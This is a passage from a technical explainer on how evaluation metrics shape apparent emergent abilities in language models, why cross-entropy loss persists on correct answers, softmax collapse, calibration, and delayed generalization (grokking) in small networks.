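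The 92% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If those two metrics were used on about 90% of all BIG-Bench tasks, we would expect them to account for about 90% of the jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial answer, because BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and most of the other metrics showed no jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps may be chance findings. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few curves will look abrupt through noise alone. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million. Its figures multiply to only about 88,000, but that is still enough for this to happen.

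Next, the researchers changed the metric while holding the task and the models fixed. They could do this only for LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This supports the wider claim that the choice of metric can produce jumps, but it doesn't test the p^L explanation, because multiple-choice grade doesn't depend on answer length.

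Selection may account for some of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues chose these tasks because their scores jumped on one metric. If noise contributed to some of those jumps, scores on a second metric would tend to look smoother even if that metric were no better.

### Creating jumps in vision networks

Researchers had not reported abrupt new abilities in vision networks, which made them a good place to run the experiment backwards. Schaeffer and colleagues took networks that improved smoothly with size and invented stricter definitions of success:

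- A small convolutional network, LeNet, classified handwritten digits. It got credit only if it classified all the digits in a group correctly, with groups of up to five.
- A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) classified handwritten characters from many alphabets, again in groups of up to five.
- Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, worked on small photographs. An image counted as reconstructed only if its squared error was below a fixed cut-off.

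All three now appeared to show emergent abilities. For the first two, the cause is again p^L. If accuracy on single images rises from 80% to 99%, accuracy on groups of five rises from 33% to 95%. The autoencoders' scores jumped because many images had similar errors, so a small improvement moved many of them past the cut-off at once.

These experiments prove that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the published jumps in language models. That claim depends on the GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

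### When one error affects the next

Tokens vary in difficulty and their errors can depend on one another, but the formula p^L assumes equal difficulty and independent errors. In addition problems, for example, someone who forgets to carry in 4750 + 3480 may write 8130 instead of 8230, an answer with one wrong digit. The same mistake in 4999 + 1 can give 4990 instead of 5000, which has three wrong digits.

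Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. They call one step of their derivation "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry" and claim only that the resulting curves have the right general shape.

How much this matters depends on the choice of p. Suppose a model gets 90% of all tokens right. If its errors are independent, it gets 35% of ten-token answers completely right. If instead it gets every token wrong in one answer out of ten and makes no errors in the rest, it gets 90% of answers right with the same per-token accuracy. Clustered errors therefore make exact match higher than p^L predicts from average accuracy, and make it rise less steeply.

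Differences between questions can also make exact-match accuracy higher than an estimate from the mean loss. Suppose two questions have ten-token answers, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.5 on the other. The average chance of an exact match is 45%, but the mean loss per token is 0.35, which gives an estimate of only exp(−10 × 0.35), or 3%.

Sinha and colleagues studied how errors spread in a deliberately simple task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. In each turn, the models had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when every turn had to be right, the accuracy of the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the formula with constant p, this drop would require an accuracy of about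 95.5% per turn or less, so the near-perfect first turn was not representative of later turns.

To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as they inserted more errors, which shows that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its earlier turns contain them. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in models that use software tools. After a call that departed from the usual sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, with the model and task held constant.

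This vicious circle lowers the average accuracy per token, which makes that average a bad input for the formula. It doesn't lower exact match, because the answer has already failed at the first error. Exact match does fall if accuracy declines even when everything so far has been right. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even with an error-free record, so long tasks fail more often than p^L predicts from the first few steps.

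The same issue arises in reasoning problems when only the final answer is scored. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, wrote questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs that take five to seven steps to answer. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that. Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the smaller models' accuracy at each step. These lines predicted the accuracy of the five best models well at every intermediate step but failed at the last.

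Son and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. That is plausible, but accumulation should make the fit a little worse at each step, not only at the end. They had only 50 questions of each type, too few to determine whether this explanation is right.

### Whether only the right answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but argues that they can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei adds that researchers optimize for their benchmarks, so benchmarks should measure the behaviour people care about.

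Edit distance can be criticized as arbitrary because it treats 39 and 98 as equally good attempts at 38, since each has one wrong digit. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested it on a BIG-Bench task in which models unscramble the letters of a word. Edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. It correlated poorly with exact match and did not reliably separate easy questions from hard ones.

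In an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda defends partial credit by comparing it to marking a student's work. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks, and nobody concludes from that one mistake that the student can't do mathematics. The published paper is more cautious and acknowledges that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

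Wei is right for someone using the model as a calculator, since a model that gets 90% of digits correct is nearly useless for long sums. But that doesn't settle whether the model itself changed suddenly. The log-probability of the correct answer is a better measure of that than edit distance, and it isn't arbitrary, because it directly determines how often the model produces that answer when sampled. In 2022, Wei and colleagues measured the equivalent loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved with model size even among small models that scored close to random.

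Wei also notes that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues can explain some of these jumps, because a partial-credit metric can still be partly all-or-nothing. BLEU, a common score for translations, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences and takes a root of the product. An output with no matching four-word sequence therefore scores zero, and if each word is independently right with probability p, a four-word sequence is right with probability only p⁴. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. This property of the metric cannot explain a sharp bend in the loss itself, which Wei reports for a task on phonetic spelling.

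### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

Schaeffer and colleagues stated their predictions before testing them, but they predicted how changing the metric would affect existing models' scores. They did not use small models to predict when a larger one would start getting answers right. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that their paper doesn't explain how to predict when or on which metrics abrupt improvements will appear, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

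Wei similarly argues that a smooth substitute for exact match would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact match in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Hu and colleagues have since provided some evidence with their HumanEval forecast, but the model they predicted was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model they used to fit the forecast, and they did not rely on loss alone.

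The formula shows why longer forecasts are difficult. A ten-token answer reaches 50% accuracy at a loss of about 0.07 per token (ln 2 divided by 10), so predicting when a model will reach that accuracy requires knowing the model size at which loss on that task falls to 0.07. Small errors in the forecast of p also have a larger effect on longer answers. If the forecast for p is 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, predicted accuracy on a 50-token answer is 36% and actual accuracy is 61%.

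Schaeffer and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions. Their May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The conference version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds that some abilities might really appear abruptly.

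## Correct answers that still incur loss

Once a network gets every training example right, its training accuracy stays at 100%, but the loss can keep falling and the weights can keep changing for as long as training continues.

Cross-entropy with a one-hot target never reaches zero at a finite margin, because softmax always leaves the wrong classes a small share of the probability. For two classes and a margin of m, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)):

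| Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 100% |

The gradient on the logits, which is the predicted probabilities minus the target, doesn't reach zero either. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02). A training step therefore raises the first logit and lowers the other two, even though the answer is already right. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the correct logit would be ten times as large. The small gradient still changes the weights, unless the gradients from different examples happen to cancel.

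Squared error can also penalize correct answers. If a network outputs (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the target is (1, 0, 0), the correct class has the highest output, but the squared error is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The gradient with respect to the outputs is (−1.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Squared error and cross-entropy respond differently when all the outputs grow together. Doubling the outputs lowers the squared error to 0.36, but tripling them raises it to 0.46, because the outputs for the wrong classes move further from their target of zero. To bring the squared error to zero, the network has to change the ratios between its outputs. Under cross-entropy, scaling up all the logits together always lowers the loss when the answer is right. If the same three numbers are logits, the loss is 1.00, and it falls to 0.91 when they are doubled, 0.83 when they are tripled, and 0.00005 when they are multiplied by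 100.

### A forum debate about leftover loss

A 2022 discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, was about whether this leftover loss explains grokking, the late rise in held-out accuracy. In *Hypothesis*, Pope (2022) asked why a network that has memorized its training data keeps learning once its training loss is close to zero.

Pope's post quotes an explanation by Rohin Shah. Memorizing takes a complicated function, so a memorizing network might give the right answers a probability of only 0.95. A general rule is simpler, and with it training can easily raise that probability to 0.99. That would cut the loss per example from 0.051 to 0.010. Both probabilities are illustrative.

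Pope disagreed, arguing that memorizing is easy because a network only has to detect each input and look up its answer. Pope thought general circuits prevail because more training examples reinforce them. Shah replied in the comments that a lookup table still needs many weights and that only one training example reinforces each entry, so the probability on the right answer could well get stuck at 0.95. Shah's more basic argument was that a network with probabilities of about 1 on all the right answers would have zero gradients and never change, so a network that does change must have lower probabilities.

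Shah made an exception for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the loss, but added that it often leaves circuits unchanged when the other gradients are zero. Weight decay may matter more than Shah suggested, because smaller weights usually produce smaller logits, which restore the gradient.

Training can also keep changing the weights when the correct class has a probability far above 0.95. Many grokking experiments use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so tiny gradients can still produce full-sized steps. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates that with Adam's default settings, the steps start to shrink only at a margin of about 18, where the correct class has a probability of roughly 0.99999999.

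Shah expected learning to be slow after memorization because the gradients are tiny. He suggested multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, once grokking had begun. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this. A rate five or ten times higher sped up learning on modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number). No increase worked on a permutation task, and a late increase on modular division destroyed the network's progress. Shah concluded that one can't simply raise the rate tenfold and called this "a hit to my story".

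Pope also pointed out that in one run the held-out loss began to fall around step 13,000, about 10,000 steps before the training loss did. Shah agreed that the leftover-loss account did not predict this. The thread gives good reason to think that leftover loss keeps changing the weights of a network that has memorized its training data, but weaker reason to think that reducing this loss makes the network generalize.

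### Falling loss with little change in direction

A precise theory describes what happens to linear classifiers after training accuracy reaches 100%. A two-class linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the sum is its answer. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin but changes no answers. The answers depend only on the direction of the weight vector, while the loss also depends on its length.

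Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that a linear classifier can separate without error. They proved that under gradient descent with small enough steps, the length of the weight vector grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t, while the loss falls as 1/t. The vector's direction converges to the one with the largest margin, but its distance from that direction typically shrinks only as 1/ln t.

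Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, a loss that falls as 1/t becomes a thousand times smaller, while a distance that shrinks as 1/ln t only halves. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

The direction changes because the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late updates therefore depend almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margins, and widening those margins can improve answers on new data.

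The theorem extends to cross-entropy with many classes, but it covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer once the network's units have stopped switching on and off. The result also depends on the optimizer. In a small two-dimensional example by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent converged to the largest-margin direction, but Adam did not.

### When the logits outgrow the arithmetic

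Deep networks can also lower their loss by scaling up their weights. In an L-layer network with standard ReLU units and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies every logit by c^L. With three layers, a 1% increase in the weights raises the logits by about 3%. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call such a step naïve loss minimization because it lowers the loss without changing any predictions.

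In small networks trained on grokking tasks such as addition modulo 113, the weight updates lined up closely with the scaling direction after training accuracy reached 100%. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, reached 0.9 in the output layers.

In exact arithmetic, the loss on a correct answer could keep falling forever, but computers round. The common float32 format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000003 to 1 gives exactly 1. In an example from Barron and colleagues, the logits are (9, −9, −9) and the first class is correct, so the true loss is about 0.00000003. Standard software subtracts the highest logit from all three, adds up the exponentials to get 1, and returns a loss of exactly zero. The gradient on the correct logit also becomes exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

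In two-class problems, Barron and colleagues put the cut-off at a margin of 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in the 64-bit format float64. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it is only 5.5, so a loss computed in bf16 is zero once the correct class has a probability above about 99.6%, and changes in the model that keep the probability above that level don't affect it. With more classes, the cut-off applies to the gap between the correct logit and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits.

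Prieto and colleagues found that without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. Setting the correct-class gradients to zero by hand stopped the improvement in much the same way. When they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalized. With an optimizer that removed the scaling part of each update, the networks generalized without the long delay.

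But collapse doesn't remove the whole gradient. In the (9, −9, −9) example, the two wrong logits keep gradients of about 0.000000015 each. The three gradients should add up to zero but no longer do. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this imbalance makes weights and internal features grow until some margins drop back below the cut-off. The missing gradient then reappears, and Adam, having adjusted to tiny gradients, takes a huge step. In the paper's runs, the loss jumped back to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in float64 was enough to prevent the spikes.

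Barron and colleagues rewrote the formula so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the standard formula, while accuracy with the rewritten formula went on to reach 85%.

Collapse can also distort results in the other direction. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes networks whose weight vectors had a fixed, very large length. The network generalized after about 25,000 steps in float32, where 31% of cases collapsed, but had not generalized after 60,000 steps in float64.

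Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained long after they have fit their data. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Liu and colleagues argue that in more practical tasks, partial collapse can still inflate the weights without visible spikes.

### Rising accuracy with rising held-out loss

On held-out data, where some answers stay wrong, larger logits can raise the loss. Suppose a two-class network becomes more accurate and also much more confident:

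| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Mean loss | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 90%, correct class at 0.7 | 10%, correct class at 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Later | 93%, correct class at 0.99 | 7%, correct class at 0.0005 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The right answers now add almost nothing to the loss, but the wrong ones add 0.53, up from 0.16. A single example has a loss of 7.6 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0005. The Brier score halves because it limits the penalty for any one answer to 2.

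Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training accuracy | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1 | 96% | 0.52 | 87.6% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 99.93% | 0.77 | 90.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 100% | 1.01 | 91.08% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 100% | 1.18 | 91.1% |

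Soudry and colleagues' theory predicts this for linear classifiers. If the final weight direction misclassifies a held-out example, that example's margin is negative and grows in magnitude as the weights grow. At a margin of −10, the loss is about 10. Even one such example makes the held-out loss grow at least in proportion to ln t. They therefore advise against treating a rising held-out loss as a reason to stop training, and recommend watching the held-out error rate instead.

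Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* when continued training is harmful. They consider linear classifiers with more parameters than examples and noisy labels, so no classifier can always be right. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits the noise and its held-out loss grows without limit. Stopping at the right time brings this loss close to the best possible value, given enough data. In their simulation, the held-out error rate also rose late in training, so following Soudry's advice would have revealed the problem. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice.

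### Overconfidence and calibration

A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. In the example above, the later network has an average confidence of 99% and is right 93% of the time, so it is overconfident.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep image classifiers of the time were often overconfident. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, the test loss dropped and then rose again, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They interpreted this as the network becoming more accurate while its probabilities got worse. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) links the overconfidence to cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the weights to grow.

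Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. After training, one divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. The order of the logits stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

For the later network in the example, the best temperature is about 2.3, which lowers the loss from 0.54 to 0.35. The earlier network is underconfident, with an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 90%. Its best temperature is 0.53, which lowers the loss from 0.48 to 0.43. When both networks use their best temperatures, the more accurate one also has the lower loss.

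In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use this idea to split the held-out loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that can be removed by adjusting the probabilities after training, and refinement error is the rest. In the example, calibration error, estimated with temperature scaling, rises from 0.05 to 0.19 while refinement error falls from 0.43 to 0.35. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their lowest values at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither part. They suggest choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling.

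Guo's finding of general overconfidence no longer holds for all image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) reported that the most recent models were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that even newer models are underconfident. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the ConvNeXt model had an accuracy of 86.2%, but its confidence was off by 9.4 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too low. An older Vision Transformer, with an accuracy of 81.8%, was off by only 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced these gaps to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the Vision Transformer.

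According to Berta and colleagues, models that see a large dataset only once are often well calibrated, but miscalibration remains common when training repeats the same data. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular task, often repeats its data and can make a well-calibrated model less so. Held-out loss and accuracy are therefore most likely to rise together in runs with many epochs.

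### Losses that cannot reach zero

Some training targets put the lowest possible loss well above zero. Label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence, takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target:

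minimum loss = −0.91 × ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.50

A network can thus have perfect accuracy while its loss is at its minimum of 0.50. The margin at this minimum is ln 91, or about 4.5, and widening it would raise the loss. If the probability of the correct class rises to 0.95, above its target of 0.91, the gradient for its logit is 0.95 − 0.91 = +0.04, so the next step lowers that logit. At a probability of 0.99, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes, the loss is 0.62.

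The same predictions at the minimum would have a loss of only 0.09 against one-hot targets. Because of this difference, a smoothed training loss is not directly comparable with an ordinary held-out loss.

In language modelling the floor comes from the text itself, which usually allows several continuations. Suppose that "She opened the" is followed by "door" half the time, "window" 30% of the time and "letter" 20% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a mean loss of

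−0.5 × ln 0.5 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.03

This number is the entropy of the next word, which is the lowest average loss possible for a model that sees only these three words. The best possible accuracy is 50%, which the model gets by always answering "door".

An overconfident model might give "door" 0.9, "window" 0.06 and "letter" 0.04. Its accuracy is also 50%, but its mean loss is 1.54. The extra 0.51 measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones, and further training can remove it.

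Even the ideal model has a loss of 0.69 each time the next word is "door" and it answers correctly. The gradient on the logit for "door" is −0.5 when that word comes next and +0.5 when another does, so the gradients cancel on average. Loss that remains on correct answers therefore doesn't always mean that the model has more to learn. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text, so a language model's loss alone doesn't show how much is left to learn.

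The entropy sets a minimum only for the loss on new text. If training repeats the same passages often enough, a model can memorize them, and its training loss can fall below 1.03 while its loss on new text rises.

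## Delayed jumps in test accuracy (grokking)

Networks that memorize their training examples usually stay bad at new ones. But *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described small networks that got every training example right early on, stayed near chance on the test examples for a long time, and then learned to answer almost all of them correctly.

The best-known case is division modulo 97, where x / y is the number that, when multiplied by y and divided by 97, leaves a remainder of x. For example, 1 / 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. A transformer with about 400,000 parameters was trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible problems. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

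Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy improved very little until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of all the problems in a task that combines permutations of five items. In this range, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. With much more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together.

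In the division run, test loss was also slow to improve. It rose from step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, whereas in the Canberra example the loss fell steadily while accuracy stayed at zero. Replacing accuracy with cross-entropy would therefore not have revealed steady progress in the division run. The network may still have been learning something useful while the loss rose, because growing logits can raise the loss on wrong answers.

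### A long rise on a logarithmic axis

Power and colleagues plotted accuracy against training steps on a logarithmic axis, where every factor of ten takes up the same width, so the 900 steps from 100 to 1,000 look as long as the 900,000 steps from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

Pope pointed out that plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis makes the rise in test accuracy look sudden. By his reading of the plot, the rise starts at about step 30,000 and levels off at about step 800,000, so it takes about three quarters of the run. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000, it covers only about a quarter of the width.

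The logarithmic axis also makes slopes hard to compare. If the test curve has the same shape on this axis as the training curve but is shifted right by a factor of 1,000, it rises 1,000 times more slowly per step. On a linear axis, the training curve would look like a vertical line at the left edge and the test curve like a long slope.

The axis explains why the jump in test accuracy looks sudden in this run, but not why it was delayed, since test accuracy was still near chance long after training accuracy was nearly perfect.

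### A linear model that groks

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports the same kind of delay in a model simple enough to solve with equations. A "teacher" multiplies each input by a fixed random weight and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form starts with different random weights and learns to copy the teacher's outputs by gradient descent on the squared error.

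This is a regression task, so accuracy has to be defined. Levi and colleagues count an example as correct if its squared error is below a cut-off ε. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so the student's errors on new examples are normally distributed around zero. The variance of these errors is the mean squared error, which is the test loss L.

An answer is correct if the error lies between −√ε and +√ε. In units of the standard deviation, √L, this range extends √(ε/L) to either side of zero. The share of a normal distribution within that range is

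accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Loss | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 68% |
| 0.00025 | 2 | 95% |

The test loss starts at about 1. When it has fallen by 99%, to about 0.01, accuracy has risen only to 25%. Most of the remaining gain comes as the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.00025.

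The jump is sharper if the student has to predict many numbers and its answer counts as correct only when their average squared error is below ε. With one output, accuracy rises from 52% to 84% as the loss falls from 2ε to ε/2. With 50 outputs, it rises from 0.1% to more than 99.99% over the same range. Averaging over many outputs brings each example's error close to the overall loss, so almost all examples cross the cut-off together.

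### Why the test loss trails the training loss

Training accuracy rises before test accuracy because the training examples vary more in some directions than in others. The formula only converts a loss into an accuracy, so it doesn't explain this order.

Suppose the training inputs have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another. The student's error along the first direction strongly affects the training loss, so gradient descent removes it quickly. Error along the second direction barely affects the training loss, so it shrinks slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, the squared error along the first direction is practically zero after 1,000 steps, but 67% remains along the second. This remaining error adds only a hundredth of its size to the training loss, but its full size to the loss on new examples, which vary equally in all directions.

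The unevenness of the training data depends on λ, the ratio of inputs to training examples. With many examples per input, the variances are all close to 1. As λ approaches 1, the smallest variance, (1 − √λ)², approaches zero. If λ is above 1, the training data doesn't vary in some directions. The student never learns the teacher's weights along those directions, so without weight decay the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/λ.

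For λ below 1, both losses eventually shrink by the same proportion at each step, at a rate of 4η(1 − √λ)², where η is the learning rate. But the test loss is then larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)². The delay is the time the test loss needs to shrink by that factor:

delay = ln(1 / (1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for λ = 0.1, where the test loss is 2.1 times the training loss, and about 56,400 steps for λ = 0.9, where it is 380 times the training loss.

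These numbers hold only in the limit of a very small ε. For ε = 0.001, the value in Levi and colleagues' experiments, their more detailed equations give delays of about 23 and 20,500 steps between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy. For λ = 0.9, the curves pass through these points:

| Step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 66% | 0.051 | 11% |
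| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 95% | 0.022 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.00006 | over 99.9% | 0.0086 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 100% | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 20,000 | 0.000002 | 100% | 0.0004 | 89% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.00025 | 95% |

Test accuracy rises steadily for more than 20,000 steps. Nothing in the student changes when the loss passes the cut-off, and Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy".

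The delay is only partly due to the choice of cut-off. At step 2,400, the test loss is nearly 90 times the training loss, regardless of the cut-off. The cut-off, ε, affects how many steps the delay lasts. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the delay from about 20,500 steps to about 2,000, without changing the student or its loss curves.

### How far the linear model applies

The formula for accuracy works because the errors are normally distributed and their variance determines both the loss and the accuracy. Levi and colleagues call this a useful peculiarity of their model. In most networks, accuracy is not a function of the loss. Their "accuracy" also depends on whether the size of an error falls below a cut-off, not on a margin.

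*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy. In the simplest version, every example has the same label and the inputs are pure noise, so the perfect rule is to ignore the inputs. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant, the bias. Its accuracy on new examples depends only on the ratio between the bias and the typical size of the weighted sum, while its loss also depends on their individual sizes.

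For example, a bias twice as large as the typical weighted sum always gives an accuracy of 97.7%, but the loss is 0.18 when the bias is 2 and the typical sum is 1, and 0.85 when they are 200 and 100.

This model also groks, and its test loss rises and then falls, as in Power and colleagues' division run. The effect is significant only when the ratio of inputs to examples is slightly below one half. Above one half, the classifier can separate the training data by fitting the noise, and it never becomes perfect on new examples. Just below one half, fitting the noise almost separates the data, so training can stay near that solution for an arbitrarily long time before moving to the correct one. The delay therefore also appears under ordinary classification accuracy, and it comes from slow learning.

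In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed jumps in test accuracy in two kinds of model without layers, linear regression (using the sign of the output as the answer) and Gaussian processes. The delay in linear regression needed only two training examples, but it also required unusual starting weights and disappeared without weight decay.

### A circuit that forms during the plateau

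Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that switches from one way of computing the answer to another, which none of these linear models can do. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. The network memorized the training pairs quickly and generalized after about 10,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set.

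By examining the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. The method resembles adding hours on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines two angles by trigonometric identities, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. For inputs a and b, the logit of answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

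cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each k is a frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. When c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from its closest rival, whose cosine is 0.998. The rivals differ from one frequency to the next, so adding the five together makes the right answer stand out.

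To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the logits. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies. It fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five, so the other frequencies had slightly hurt performance.

They then used the same operations on earlier checkpoints to define two progress measures, continuous quantities that track the circuit as it forms:

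- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the five key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorization, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

The measures divide training into three phases:

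| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The training and test losses both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network built the circuit it later used to answer test questions. Test accuracy jumped in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed the memorized solution.

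Leftover memorization can hide a working circuit. Suppose that on a test question with two possible answers, the circuit adds 5 to the margin but memorized associations subtract 8. The margin is −3, so the answer is wrong and the loss is 3.05. With the circuit alone, the loss would be 0.007. If the circuit later adds 8 and the memorized associations subtract only 1, the margin becomes 7 and the loss falls to 0.001. Most of this improvement comes from the weakening of the memorized associations.

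Training really does change how the network computes its answers, since the finished network uses an algorithm that was absent early on. The change is gradual because the circuit grows over thousands of epochs, but some quantities inside the network change at an uneven pace. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and much faster during cleanup, and the restricted loss falls at a different rate once the test loss starts to drop.

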